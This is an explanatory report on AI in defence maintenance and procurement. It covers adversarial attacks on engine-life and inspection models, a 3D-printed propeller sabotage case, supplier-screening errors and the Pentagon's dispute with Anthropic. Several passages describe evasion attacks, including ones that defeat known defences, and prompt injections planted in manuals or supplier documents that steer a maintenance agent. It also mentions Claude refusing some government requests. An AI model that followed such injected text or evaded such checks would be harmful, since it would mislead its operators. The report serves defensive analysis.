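Part of this result comes from the decision rule. The system puts a margin of about 28 cycles on either side of each prediction. As printed, the rule calls for immediate maintenance only if the upper end of this range falls below 25 cycles, which would require a negative predicted life. The reported results make sense only if the system used the lower end, so that any prediction below about 53 cycles triggered maintenance. A less cautious rule would have produced fewer false alarms and missed more failures.

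The model's predictions were also much easier to lower than to raise. The best attacks calculated for each window could typically lower the predicted life by 67 cycles but raise it by only 9. In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, false data mostly made engines look healthier. A depot therefore cannot assume its own model is safe from manipulation in either direction until someone has tested it.

Much of the evidence still comes from one NASA simulation. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), which tests attacks by participants who train a model together, also uses its data. Arunkumar and colleagues included real records, but these came from one compressor on the Porto metro and covered two failures.

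### Attacks on inspection images

Research on inspection has reached a similar conclusion, though from less evidence. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that existing anomaly detectors perform substantially worse under attack. It proposes adversarial training, which involves generating attacked examples and training the model to classify them correctly. Because anomaly detectors have few real defects to learn from, the method first creates artificial ones by heavily distorting images of sound parts.

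*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) describes an earlier test on a real product, with attacks on a classifier that inspects babies' soothers. Adversarial training worked well as a defence, while ready-made defences worked against only some of the attacks.

Much less is known about newer assistants that answer questions about images. *RobustMAD* (2026) reports that their use in industrial inspection has received far less attention than general question answering about images, and that existing robustness datasets for inspection cover only visual corruption. Misleading instructions from the user could also cause errors, but these datasets do not test for them.

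### What an attacker would need

The strongest attacks assume that the attacker has a copy of the model. Attackers without a copy may still succeed, because attacks can transfer between models. If a supplier has adapted a public model, the attacker can use the public version as a good substitute for developing the attack. Once computed, a universal perturbation can be applied to new inputs without further calculation.

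Inserting the false data is probably harder. Mode and Hoque imagine an attacker who attaches a device to the network that connects an aircraft's electronics. They cite a US government alert warning that some of these networks are vulnerable, but the attacker would still need physical access to a military aircraft. Breaking into the server that receives the data on the ground seems easier.

An intruder on that server might be able to change the predicted life directly, without calculating any gradients. Evasion makes most sense when the attacker controls the incoming data but not the model or its output, for example after breaking into a company that only collects and forwards sensor readings. At an inspection station, the method also depends on the attacker's access. Someone who can alter photographs before they reach the model could use the invisible changes described above, whereas someone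 who can only mark the blade needs a visible pattern that works under different lighting and from different angles.

An attacker may not have to falsify every reading. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on models that forecast household electricity use. By choosing which time steps to alter, the attacker raised the error to as much as 2.42 times its normal level while altering fewer than 10% of them. The paper measures the error only at the attacked steps, so the effect on the whole forecast was smaller, and it assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

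### The propeller that failed in flight

An attacker can make a part fail without fooling any model. *dr0wned* (Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a 3D printer costing about $1,250 and a $500 drone. The imagined victim was a hobbyist who prints replacement propellers at home.

They emailed the victim a link to an archive containing a program, which they had disguised as a PDF using a known flaw in WinRAR, a tool for opening compressed files. They gained control of the computer when the victim clicked on the program. They then found the propeller's design file, downloaded it, and worked out how to weaken the part without changing its appearance.

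The researchers first tried drilling holes near the joint between the blades and the central cap, but this had little effect. They then edited the design file to put gaps inside the joint. Gaps smaller than 0.1 mm made no useful difference, and larger ones broke the propeller within seconds. They settled on 0.1 mm, added some internal support to make the part last a little longer, and replaced the victim's file with the altered one.

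In the laboratory, a normal propeller ran at over 15,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for more than five minutes, while a sabotaged one broke after about ten seconds, at 10,457 rpm. In the flight test, the drone carried one sabotaged propeller and three normal ones. The sabotaged propeller survived three rapid climbs but broke on the fourth, 1 minute and 43 seconds into the flight, and the drone fell. The crash destroyed a motor and the camera.

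Belikovetsky and colleagues argue that similar attacks could work on industrial machines that print metal parts. They did not test this, and a defence manufacturer, unlike a hobbyist, would normally scan a critical part for internal flaws. But their experiment used ordinary hacking tools to carry out the whole attack, from a phishing email to a physical failure, whereas the engine studies were done entirely on computers. A supplier that secures its inspection model but not its design files and factory equipment leaves the easier targets exposed, and the security rules for contractors do little to prevent this.

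The scan after production becomes the last check against such sabotage. If a model reads the scan, an attacker could try to alter both the design file and the scan image. An inspector who occasionally cuts open or load-tests a part would still have a good chance of finding the flaw.

### Whether the usual defences hold

Engineers already reject sensor readings outside a plausible range. This catches broken sensors, but attackers can keep their changes within that range. Arunkumar and colleagues tested a similar limit on predicted life, and an attacker who stayed within it could still cause false alarms in 53% of healthy windows.

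Comparing sensors with each other is more demanding. If the exhaust temperature rises while every related reading stays the same, something is probably wrong, even if each value is plausible alone. The study used a statistical detector based on the Mahalanobis distance to flag unusual combinations of readings. It also tested adversarial training and its own check, which compares each prediction with the engine's history. An engine with 80 cycles left should have about 70 left after ten more cycles. A prediction of 95 is impossible without a repair, and a prediction of 30 should be investigated.

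The table shows how often an attacker caused a false alarm about a healthy engine despite each defence. In the last column, the attacker knows the defence and designs the false readings to get past it.

| Defence | Universal attack | Attack designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | Not applicable |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Comparison of sensor readings | 0.0% | 50.4% |
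| Comparison with the engine's history | 0.6% | 4.6% |

A defence that stops a known attack completely may therefore fail half the time against someone who has studied it. A supplier's claim that its model resists attack means little without a description of who attacked it and what they knew. The history check did best because the engine's past predictions limit what the next one can be, which leaves the attacker fewer options. It also sent only 2.7% of ordinary windows to a person for review.

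The check's advantage shrinks against a patient attacker. The 4.6% applies to a single false prediction after a history of unaltered ones. An attacker who lowers the estimate gradually can stay within the tolerance at each step, because every accepted prediction joins the history used to check the next. This gradual attack produced false alarms in 64% of healthy windows. Resetting the history after a trusted inspection every 25 cycles reduced the figure to 48%, but resetting it every 50 cycles did not help. The patient attacker also hid failing engines 22% of the time, with or without the check.

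An attacker can also exploit the defence by making readings look suspicious, so that the system refers decisions to a human planner. Arunkumar and colleagues forced it to refer 96% of decisions this way. The planners would know that something was wrong, but they would have to review nearly every engine themselves until somebody found the cause. They could do this only if the depot still had people who can judge an engine without the model.

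### When an AI agent writes the work order

In the same study, a language model received the prediction, looked up the procedure in a manual and wrote the maintenance order. This gives an attacker a second way in, through prompt injection. The attacker might insert a false passage in the manual saying that a service bulletin requires immediate replacement. The model could then order the replacement while still reporting the engine's remaining life correctly, so checking that number would not reveal the attack.

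Passages of this kind changed the agent's decision in 29% of attacked cases. The researchers then had ordinary software work out the appropriate urgency from the sensor estimate and reject any order with a different urgency. This necessarily brought the rate to zero, but it did not protect other parts of the order, such as part numbers. A second check, which traced whether those details came from retrieved text, caught the injections that changed them.

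The urgency check made sensor attacks more successful when it was used alone. Without the check, the agent sometimes cautiously ordered an inspection when false readings pointed to an imminent failure. The check overrode this choice and enforced the decision that followed from the false readings, which raised the attack's success rate from 54% to 88%. Adding the history check lowered the rate to 12%.

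The agents often got the decision wrong without any attack. Arunkumar and colleagues gave five freely available language models a three-line rule for turning predicted life into a maintenance decision. On the first attempt, the models broke the rule in 41% to 65% of ordinary cases, mostly by ordering an inspection when the rule required immediate maintenance or none. The models were fairly small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But a few lines of code can apply such a rule correctly every time, so a depot has little reason to use a language model for that step.

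## Screening suppliers with AI: errors and manipulation in decisions

Defence buyers also use AI to judge the firms that make the parts. Screening software can flag a firm such as the machine shop for foreign control, weak finances, late deliveries or suspected counterfeiting. A wrong flag is hard to recognise because no test can confirm a firm's honesty as conclusively as an X-ray can show whether a blade is cracked.

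The US Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys spare parts, fuel and clothing for the armed forces, has described its screening in some detail.

### DLA's models and their data

DLA introduced a tool called Business Decision Analytics in 2018. Five months later, Michael Scott, then deputy director of its logistics operations, told Federal News Network that the tool used machine learning to rate the risk of a purchase based on the supplier, the item and the price. It was scanning about a million bids a day and had flagged more than 350 suppliers as high-risk. DLA counts suppliers by CAGE code, an identifier the government issues to each firm or site.

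Much of the data comes from Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells business records. According to Defense One's *DLA turns to analytics to fight fraudulent contractors* (2017), the data covers bankruptcies, late payments, lawsuits, time in business, foreign ownership, and links to parent companies and subsidiaries. Route Fifty's *DOD looks to analytics to fight fraudulent contractors* (2017) adds that DLA wanted this data for up to 35,000 suppliers. The tool combines it with government records, including delivery and quality scores from the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS) and entries in the federal register of contractors.

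The number of flags has grown greatly. In *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Illuminate Supply Chain Risk* (Roberts, 2025), DLA's chief information officer writes that the supplier models have analysed 43,000 vendors and identified more than 19,000 as potentially high risk. He also describes one success, in which information from the tool prompted an investigation of a supplier. The supplier claimed to make weapon parts in the United States but had them made in Turkey, and sent technical data there without the required export licences. The suspect pleaded guilty.

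Other parts of the Pentagon buy similar services or build their own. In 2021, DLA itself hired LMI and Exiger for a pilot that used Exiger's AI platform to study risks in vital supply chains (ExecutiveBiz, *LMI, Exiger Team to Support DLA's AI-Powered Supply Chain Program*, 2021). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors with access to classified information, told GovCIO Media & Research that it uses AI tools and commercial data to find relationships and anomalies it might otherwise miss (*Pentagon Using AI to Protect Supply Chains*).

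### From a flag to a decision

A flag from the DLA tool is formally only advice. Under *Business Decision Analytics (BDA) dashboard*, a section of DLA's purchasing rules, buyers may choose whether to use the tool, but should consider it for new suppliers, critical items and sharp price rises, among other cases. They must not rely on its data alone to decide that a firm is fit to receive a contract or that a price is reasonable. If the tool's data conflicts with the record it came from, the original record prevails.

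A buyer who finds something suspicious must notify DLA's fraud lawyers and the official who maintains the Defense Contractor Review List. *Obtaining information*, another section of the rules, sets out how the list works. Each entry has one code for the reason, such as financial difficulties or suspected fraud, and another for what buyers should do. They might have to ask for proof of where a part came from, inspect goods at the factory, or send any proposed award through a fraud monitor. Only firms that the government has barred, suspended or proposed to bar are off limits altogether, with some exceptions that the fraud staff can direct.

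Being on the list still puts a firm at a disadvantage. DLA makes many small purchases automatically, but if a listed firm submits the lowest bid, the system removes the bid from the automated process and passes it to a person. The firm may still win, but it has to wait until someone has time to review the bid. Scott also said in 2018 that the tool had allowed DLA to put controls in its systems to stop bad actors from getting business, which suggests that the tool does more than advise.

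### Why most flags can be wrong

Supplier screening has the same trouble with rare cases as the backdoor detectors. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 suppliers are risky, and the model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Truly risky | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15%, are correct, because the base rate (the share of firms that are truly risky) is just 1%.

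The model would still save reviewers a lot of time. If checking a firm takes a day, one person could check every flagged firm in about two and a half years, compared with more than 40 years for all 10,000 suppliers. But the reviewer would clear more than five firms for each risky one found. The model would also miss ten risky firms, and a buyer might trust them more because they weren't flagged.

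A flag can mean extra paperwork, a delayed order or a lost order for a sound firm. In the example, the model wrongly flags 495 sound firms, and it is likely to flag many of them again each time it runs because the features that misled it remain. A large prime contractor can absorb the delay, but a shop with 30 employees may depend on a few orders.

Reducing false flags raises the share of correct flags much more than catching the last few risky firms. If the model caught all 100 risky firms, the share would rise only to 17%. If it instead wrongly flagged only 1% of sound firms, the share would rise to 48%. A second check with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged firms, would leave about 106 flags, 81 of them correct. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes. A reviewer who looks up the same Dun & Bradstreet record that misled the model will repeat the error.

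DLA's real figures are harder to interpret. Its models have marked 19,000 vendors, 44% of the total, as potentially high risk, but Roberts does not report how many deserved the label. For even half of those marks to be right, more than a fifth of all vendors would have to be bad suppliers. "Potentially high risk" may be a loose label that triggers no more than a second look, and it covers overpricing as well as fraud. But because it applies to nearly half of all vendors, it does little to help a buyer decide which one to examine first.

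Neither the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, nor the Pentagon's inspector general appears to have published an audit of DLA's models, though GAO has examined the Pentagon's supplier data and its handling of fraud. The closest accuracy figure is for other products. According to GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), the Air Force assessed three commercial tools in 2024 and found their supply chain maps 60% to 70% accurate. The tools reported risks where none existed and missed some suppliers.

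### Errors without an attacker

Missing data is probably the biggest problem. The Pentagon estimates that it has more than 200,000 suppliers, and it knows little about most of them. One of its projects has identified the country of origin of the top two tiers of suppliers for 30,000 of the F-35's 40,000 parts. But officials told GAO that they had this information for less than 10% of the suppliers that provide components and raw materials for those parts. DLA used an outside company to survey 63 of its suppliers, and only five gave complete answers. Those that declined said that no contract required them to answer or that they did not want to share proprietary information.

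A model with data on only the upper tiers of a supply chain can easily miss risks further down. For the MQ-9 Reaper drone, data on the prime contractor and three tiers of suppliers showed firms mainly in the United States, with some in Europe. A separate study that went deeper found Chinese involvement in lower tiers.

Scoring systems also differ in how they treat missing data. In the Pentagon's SPRS, a supplier with at least one contract but no data on the scored factors appears as green, with an asterisk instead of a number, according to SPRS's *Supplier Risk Report*. DLA's purchasing rules, by contrast, list having no history with DLA and having no SPRS score as signs of risk. They also list a manufacturer's address in a residential neighbourhood, so an honest machinist who has just started a business in a home garage would match all three signs.

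Records also go out of date. During a visit to the F-35 assembly line, Pentagon officials noticed robotic arms from a German manufacturer that now had a Chinese owner. A database that still listed the firm as German-owned would not have flagged it. Collecting more data does not necessarily help if it is lost or altered in transit. The Pentagon's Advana platform collects data from 437 systems, and MeriTalk reported that the inspector general had found several required controls missing between the platform and those systems.

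A model that learns to recognise fraud needs confirmed examples, and these are scarce. GAO's *DOD Fraud Risk Management* (2024) counts the procurement fraud cases that military investigators closed between fiscal years 2015 and 2021. The totals ranged from 444 at the Navy's investigative service to 1,165 at the Pentagon's own, and they included unproven allegations. Some records had no field to mark a case as procurement fraud, so an analyst had to read the description. The known cases also leave out any fraud that investigators missed, so a model trained on them may learn to spot only careless fraudsters.

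The last source of error is the person who reads the score. Roberts lists overreliance among the limits of AI. A busy buyer may accept a flag because nobody gets blamed for avoiding a "high-risk" supplier, or accept the absence of one because checking takes time. Buyers may also trust a tool too little. One programme official told GAO that a commercial tool showed so many unverified links between suppliers that its information was unreliable, and a buyer who distrusts a tool for this reason will probably ignore its correct warnings too. Roberts gives no figures on how often DLA's buyers follow or overrule the tool.

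### How a supplier could shape the result

There is strong evidence that fraudsters have long hidden behind shell companies. DLA has seen suppliers deliver bad parts, abandon their CAGE code before anyone catches them, and start again under a new one. Defense One described others who register a new code in a real firm's name but with their own bank details. Both tricks work against a model that judges a code by its history, because the fraudster gets either a blank record or another firm's good one. In the second case, the real firm may also end up with the complaints.

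Failing to identify a supplier's true owner can have serious consequences. *DOD Fraud Risk Management* (Bagdoyan, 2025), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, describes a contractor who used shell companies to pose as American-owned and sent restricted military data to a foreign manufacturer. The defective parts that came back led to the grounding of 47 fighter aircraft. POGO's *Contractors Use Shell Games to Hide Owners, Cheat Taxpayers* describes a man barred from government contracting who set up companies in the names of relatives and fictitious people. He sold the Pentagon $2.8 million in defective aircraft parts before going to prison.

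These schemes deceived officials and got past their databases, but there is no public evidence of whether they also got past an AI model. Still, a model that relies on unreliable data will be unreliable too. Contractors report their own ownership, and the Pentagon often cannot verify it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). The newspaper also described a $420 million bomb contract that the Air Force scrapped after a competitor complained that the winner was foreign-owned and had ties to a sanctioned Russian oligarch.

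Software can make some of this harder. GAO's *Defense Procurement* includes examples of bidders for the same contract that shared addresses and managers, and in one case a bidder was potentially related to a firm the government had excluded. A computer can compare addresses across thousands of bids far more easily than a buyer can.

A supplier could plausibly plant favourable information about itself in public, but this is less well documented. GAO lists press releases and membership of industry organisations among the sources that commercial tools use. A supplier writes its own press releases, so it could invent an American factory or a long list of customers. It could also plant a false story linking a competitor to a sanctioned company. This might be more effective, because a single false flag can exclude the competitor from an automated purchase. However, the problems that GAO reports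 with these tools are ordinary errors rather than deliberate deception.

Manipulation through text aimed at a language model is more speculative still. A supplier could hide a sentence in a brochure or financial statement telling the model to rate the firm as low risk, a form of the prompt injection described earlier. This would work only if a language model read the supplier's documents and could influence the score. DLA's published descriptions of Business Decision Analytics suggest that it mainly processes database records, which would leave little room for such an attack. That may change as buyers automate more of the reading. In a research call reproduced by G2Xchange, DLA seeks an AI tool that would automatically retrieve vendors' public financial data and work out how economically dependent they are on the agency. If a language model reads the filings, it would be safer to have it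 extract only the figures and let ordinary software do the calculation.

### The case for screening, and its safeguards

The main argument for these tools is that people cannot check so many firms. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that the counterintelligence agency had just over 470 staff for industrial security in fiscal year 2025 and carried out about 4,600 security reviews. At that pace, reviewing 200,000 suppliers once would take more than 40 years. The comparison is rough, because these reviews cover firms with security clearances and go deeper than a supplier check. But DLA's buyers face similar limits. GAO found that Pentagon contracting officers lacked the time, resources or training to examine a company's ownership in depth.

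Vendors make the same argument more strongly. In *Defence supply chain resilience*, Rowe presents the view of David Janson of Fivecast that reviewing all the relevant material by hand is "impossible". Fivecast sells software for searching public sources, so Janson has an obvious interest in saying this, but he seems to be right about the volume. Without a model, buyers would still have to choose which firms to check, probably out of habit or because a competitor complained.

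Human review is the main safeguard in DLA's rules, but the shortage of time that justifies using the tool also weakens the review. Review helps most when the reviewer checks information the model did not use, for example by phoning a previous customer or visiting the vendor's address. DLA cannot do this for 19,000 vendors, so it would have to rank its flags or raise the threshold for flagging a vendor.

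Recorded reasons make a review faster and easier to challenge. DLA requires buyers to document the contract file, and Roberts suggests that a future tool could produce a daily list of high-risk suppliers with the reasons for each. A reviewer can check a reason such as "foreign parent company, according to a 2019 record", but not a score of 82 on its own.

Firms have only a limited ability to appeal. Officials may discuss performance information on the review list with a supplier, but not ongoing investigations that could lead to a fraud case or a ban. DLA also marks four categories on the list "do not discuss", including counterfeit and substandard goods. It has good reason for this secrecy, since a warning would let a fraudster destroy evidence or switch to a new CAGE code, but an honest firm suspected of selling counterfeits may never find out why its orders have stopped. Small businesses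 have some protection if a buyer formally finds them unfit after a negative survey, because the case then goes to the Small Business Administration. A firm that is simply passed over has no such recourse. DLA could reduce the harm by letting suppliers see and correct the basic facts it holds about them, such as ownership, address and bankruptcies, without revealing any suspicions.

DLA's officials review the list every month, and a board reviews it every quarter and removes firms whose problems have been resolved. These reviews correct individual entries but do not measure how well the model performs. To measure that, DLA would have to record each flag and later compare it with what the supplier delivered. It would also have to give some flagged firms a closely inspected trial order, because it learns nothing about the performance of firms it turns away. Finding the risky firms that the model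 missed is harder. In the illustrative example, a reviewer would have to check an average of more than 900 unflagged suppliers to find one risky firm.

The Pentagon has been slow to collect the outcomes needed for such a comparison. In 2024, GAO reported that the Pentagon had no plans to obtain and analyse information from proven procurement fraud cases. It has since set up a working group to do this, with a target date of November 2025, but 13 of GAO's 17 fraud recommendations were still open that May, according to Bagdoyan.

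## Losing a supplier: the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a supply chain risk. The Pentagon knew Anthropic well, whereas DLA's screening tools mostly rate firms that buyers know little about. The designation followed a disagreement over what the military could use Claude for, and the Pentagon did not claim to have found a leak or a backdoor. Contractors had to plan for losing a tool that still worked.

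### From classified networks to a ban

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public account of the dispute. Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first developer of leading AI models to deploy them on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

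The terms for Claude Gov were looser than those for the public version. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

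On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

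Hegseth signed the formal decisions on 3 March, under two different laws. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, and extended the ban to defence contracts. No US company had publicly received such a designation under these laws before, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax.

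### Two laws, two definitions

The first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised technology industry left Pentagon networks open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
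| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from contractors' work for it |
| Whom this binds | Contractors and subcontractors that supply those systems | Contractors and subcontractors working for the Pentagon, and possibly civilian agencies later |
| Position in early December 2026 | A court has set the designation aside | The designation is in force |

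Both laws require the Pentagon to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires it to tell Congress which alternatives it considered. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that under Section 4713, the supplier has 60 days to take its case directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Reuters reported that an interagency review could extend a ban under Section 4713 to the civilian government.

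A firm that sells blade-inspection models would fit both definitions if it secretly trained a model for a foreign government to pass cracked blades. If it openly trained the model to refuse to inspect parts for a certain weapon, it would probably fit only the second definition, and only if "manipulate" includes changes that the seller makes for honest reasons.

Neither designation authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, and government lawyers conceded in the California case that the ban had no statutory basis. A contractor can therefore still use Claude to design parts for airliners. But if the same engineers and software also serve military programmes, the contractor has to separate the two kinds of work or give up Claude for both.

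### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, in separate courts. On 26 March the California court blocked the designation under Section 3252, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced on social media. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict. The second order removed most of the first order's benefit to contractors, who still could not use Claude in Pentagon work.

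The final rulings also reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court found that the Pentagon had exceeded Section 3252, skipped required procedures, denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and punished it for its public statements. The Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under Section 4713 by two votes to one, and said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

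Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including by the full court, on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision appears to have become public by early December 2026. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a thin basis for a forecast, and contractors should plan as if the ban will last.

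### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that a buyer cannot fully inspect a model and has to rely on the company that trains it. Anthropic decides what Claude will refuse to do, and a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not perform national security functions. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the law is concerned with the company's actions, whatever its motives.

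Two episodes partly supported the fear. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Even a Lawfare analysis that considered the designation unlawful granted that Claude poses "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

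The California court relied on undisputed evidence that the department and its cloud providers test each Claude model before using it. The TrojAI results partly support the Pentagon because they show that such tests can miss a backdoor, but this is true of every vendor's models. The government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case for singling out Anthropic rested on distrust of the company.

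### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argues that the laws are about sabotage and subversion, and that a saboteur does not announce its restrictions in a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed on Section 3252, finding that Congress had aimed the law at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". This seems right, since a supplier that openly refuses a term is not normally an adversary.

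Section 4713 is a harder question because its wording is broader. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says in its petition that the majority read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". The company argues that a law about hostile foreign actors now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The objection has merit, because developers of commercial language models generally train them to refuse some requests. If that is enough for designation, buyers can no longer tell from the label whether a vendor is dangerous or merely unwilling to accept a contract term.

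Anthropic also disputes that it could interfere with an operation. Once Claude runs on Pentagon systems, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and its usage terms are only a contractual promise. A new version must pass the Pentagon's tests before it replaces the old one. The government eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit thought it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests. One such case in the California record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

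Finally, Anthropic points to the government's behaviour. On 4 March, a day after the formal decision, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here". In April Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model for finding and fixing software flaws. The California ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) soon began deploying it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so if the reports are correct, part of the department began deploying a new Anthropic model within weeks of the order to remove the company's products.

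In a CNBC interview described in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". An exception for a uniquely useful tool can be sensible, and a vendor's restrictions on weapons may not matter for finding software flaws. But such an exception is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a model that looks for weaknesses in government software would give a saboteur an excellent opportunity.

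On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two restrictions in the court record. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not use it for "war activities" or "supply chain activities", which does not rule out other uses.

### What contractors had to find and remove

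A prime contractor that received the order in March first had to work out where it used Claude. Its own subscriptions would be easy to list. Models it rented through a cloud provider would take longer, and those inside other companies' products longer still. The mechanics' repair assistant might run on Claude without its vendor having disclosed it, and an update might have added Claude to a subcontractor's planning software. Purchasing records would also omit personal accounts, like the one WIRED's sources say an Accenture contractor used.

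The designation also left it unclear whether a contractor could still deliver software that an engineer had already written with Claude, such as the program that reads blade measurements. In a brief quoted by the California court, trade associations complained that their members had "no clear guidance" on products that contain work done with Anthropic's help, and described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and disrupted workflows. An AI bill of materials would help to find Claude inside a product, but it would not necessarily show whether programmers had used Claude to write the code.

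Many companies reacted before they knew what the order covered. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One of its partners replaced Claude in a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defence agency.

### How long a replacement takes

The Pentagon allowed 180 days, but this was a deadline and not a measurement of how long the work takes. Much of the time goes into approval. An accredited system is one that an official has authorised for use after reviewing its security, and replacing its model can mean repeating part of that review. For the mechanics' assistant, the work might look like this:

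1. The contractor finds another model with approval for the same kind of data. If several are already available on its cloud platform, this may take days. A vendor that is new to classified work could need far longer, given that Anthropic's own clearance took 18 months.
2. Programmers adapt the assistant's instructions and its connections to the manuals and repair records, because models respond differently to the same wording.
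3. Technicians test the new model on real repair questions and compare its answers with those of the old model and of experienced mechanics.
4. The responsible official reviews the changes and authorises the system again.

These steps add up when many systems need them at once. Suppose a prime contractor has 12 such tools, each taking five weeks to test and approve. One team would need 60 weeks, more than twice the time allowed. Three teams working in parallel would need 20 weeks, if the company could find enough people with the right clearances.

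It would have been risky for a contractor to wait for the courts before acting. The California court's final ruling came 175 days after the removal order, only five days before the deadline, and it left the other designation in place.

Dependence on one vendor was a weakness whichever side is right. The Pentagon had either let an unreliable supplier become embedded in classified work or made contractors stop using a sound product in their military work. In both cases, a depot with no alternative would have had to go back to paper manuals.

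### Ways to avoid depending on one vendor

The most direct remedy is to approve several models for the same task. The contractor can then switch if one becomes unavailable, but it has to pay for testing each of them, and more companies may handle its controlled data. Approving several models also gives less protection if the same problem could affect more than one vendor. A Hegseth memo of January 2026 requires every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use", and that demand could cause disputes with several vendors. If each of two vendors had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, the chance of losing both would be 1 in 400 if their problems were unrelated, but 1 in 40 if losing one raised the chance of losing the other to one half.

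A portable interface makes switching easier. The contractor connects all its tools to a gateway, a program that passes requests to whichever model is in use, instead of connecting each tool directly to Claude. Programmers can then change the model in one place. However, the gateway becomes an attractive target for attackers because every prompt goes through it and it holds the login credentials for every model. If the gateway fails, every tool stops working.

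The gateway also does not make two models equally good. Suppose the old model answered 480 of 500 repair questions correctly and the new one answers 475. The scores are close, but the new model may have fixed 15 old errors and introduced 20 new ones. Mechanics who have learned which answers to double-check would not expect the new errors. The contractor needs to keep a set of test questions up to date and run it on the backup model regularly, before it needs the backup.

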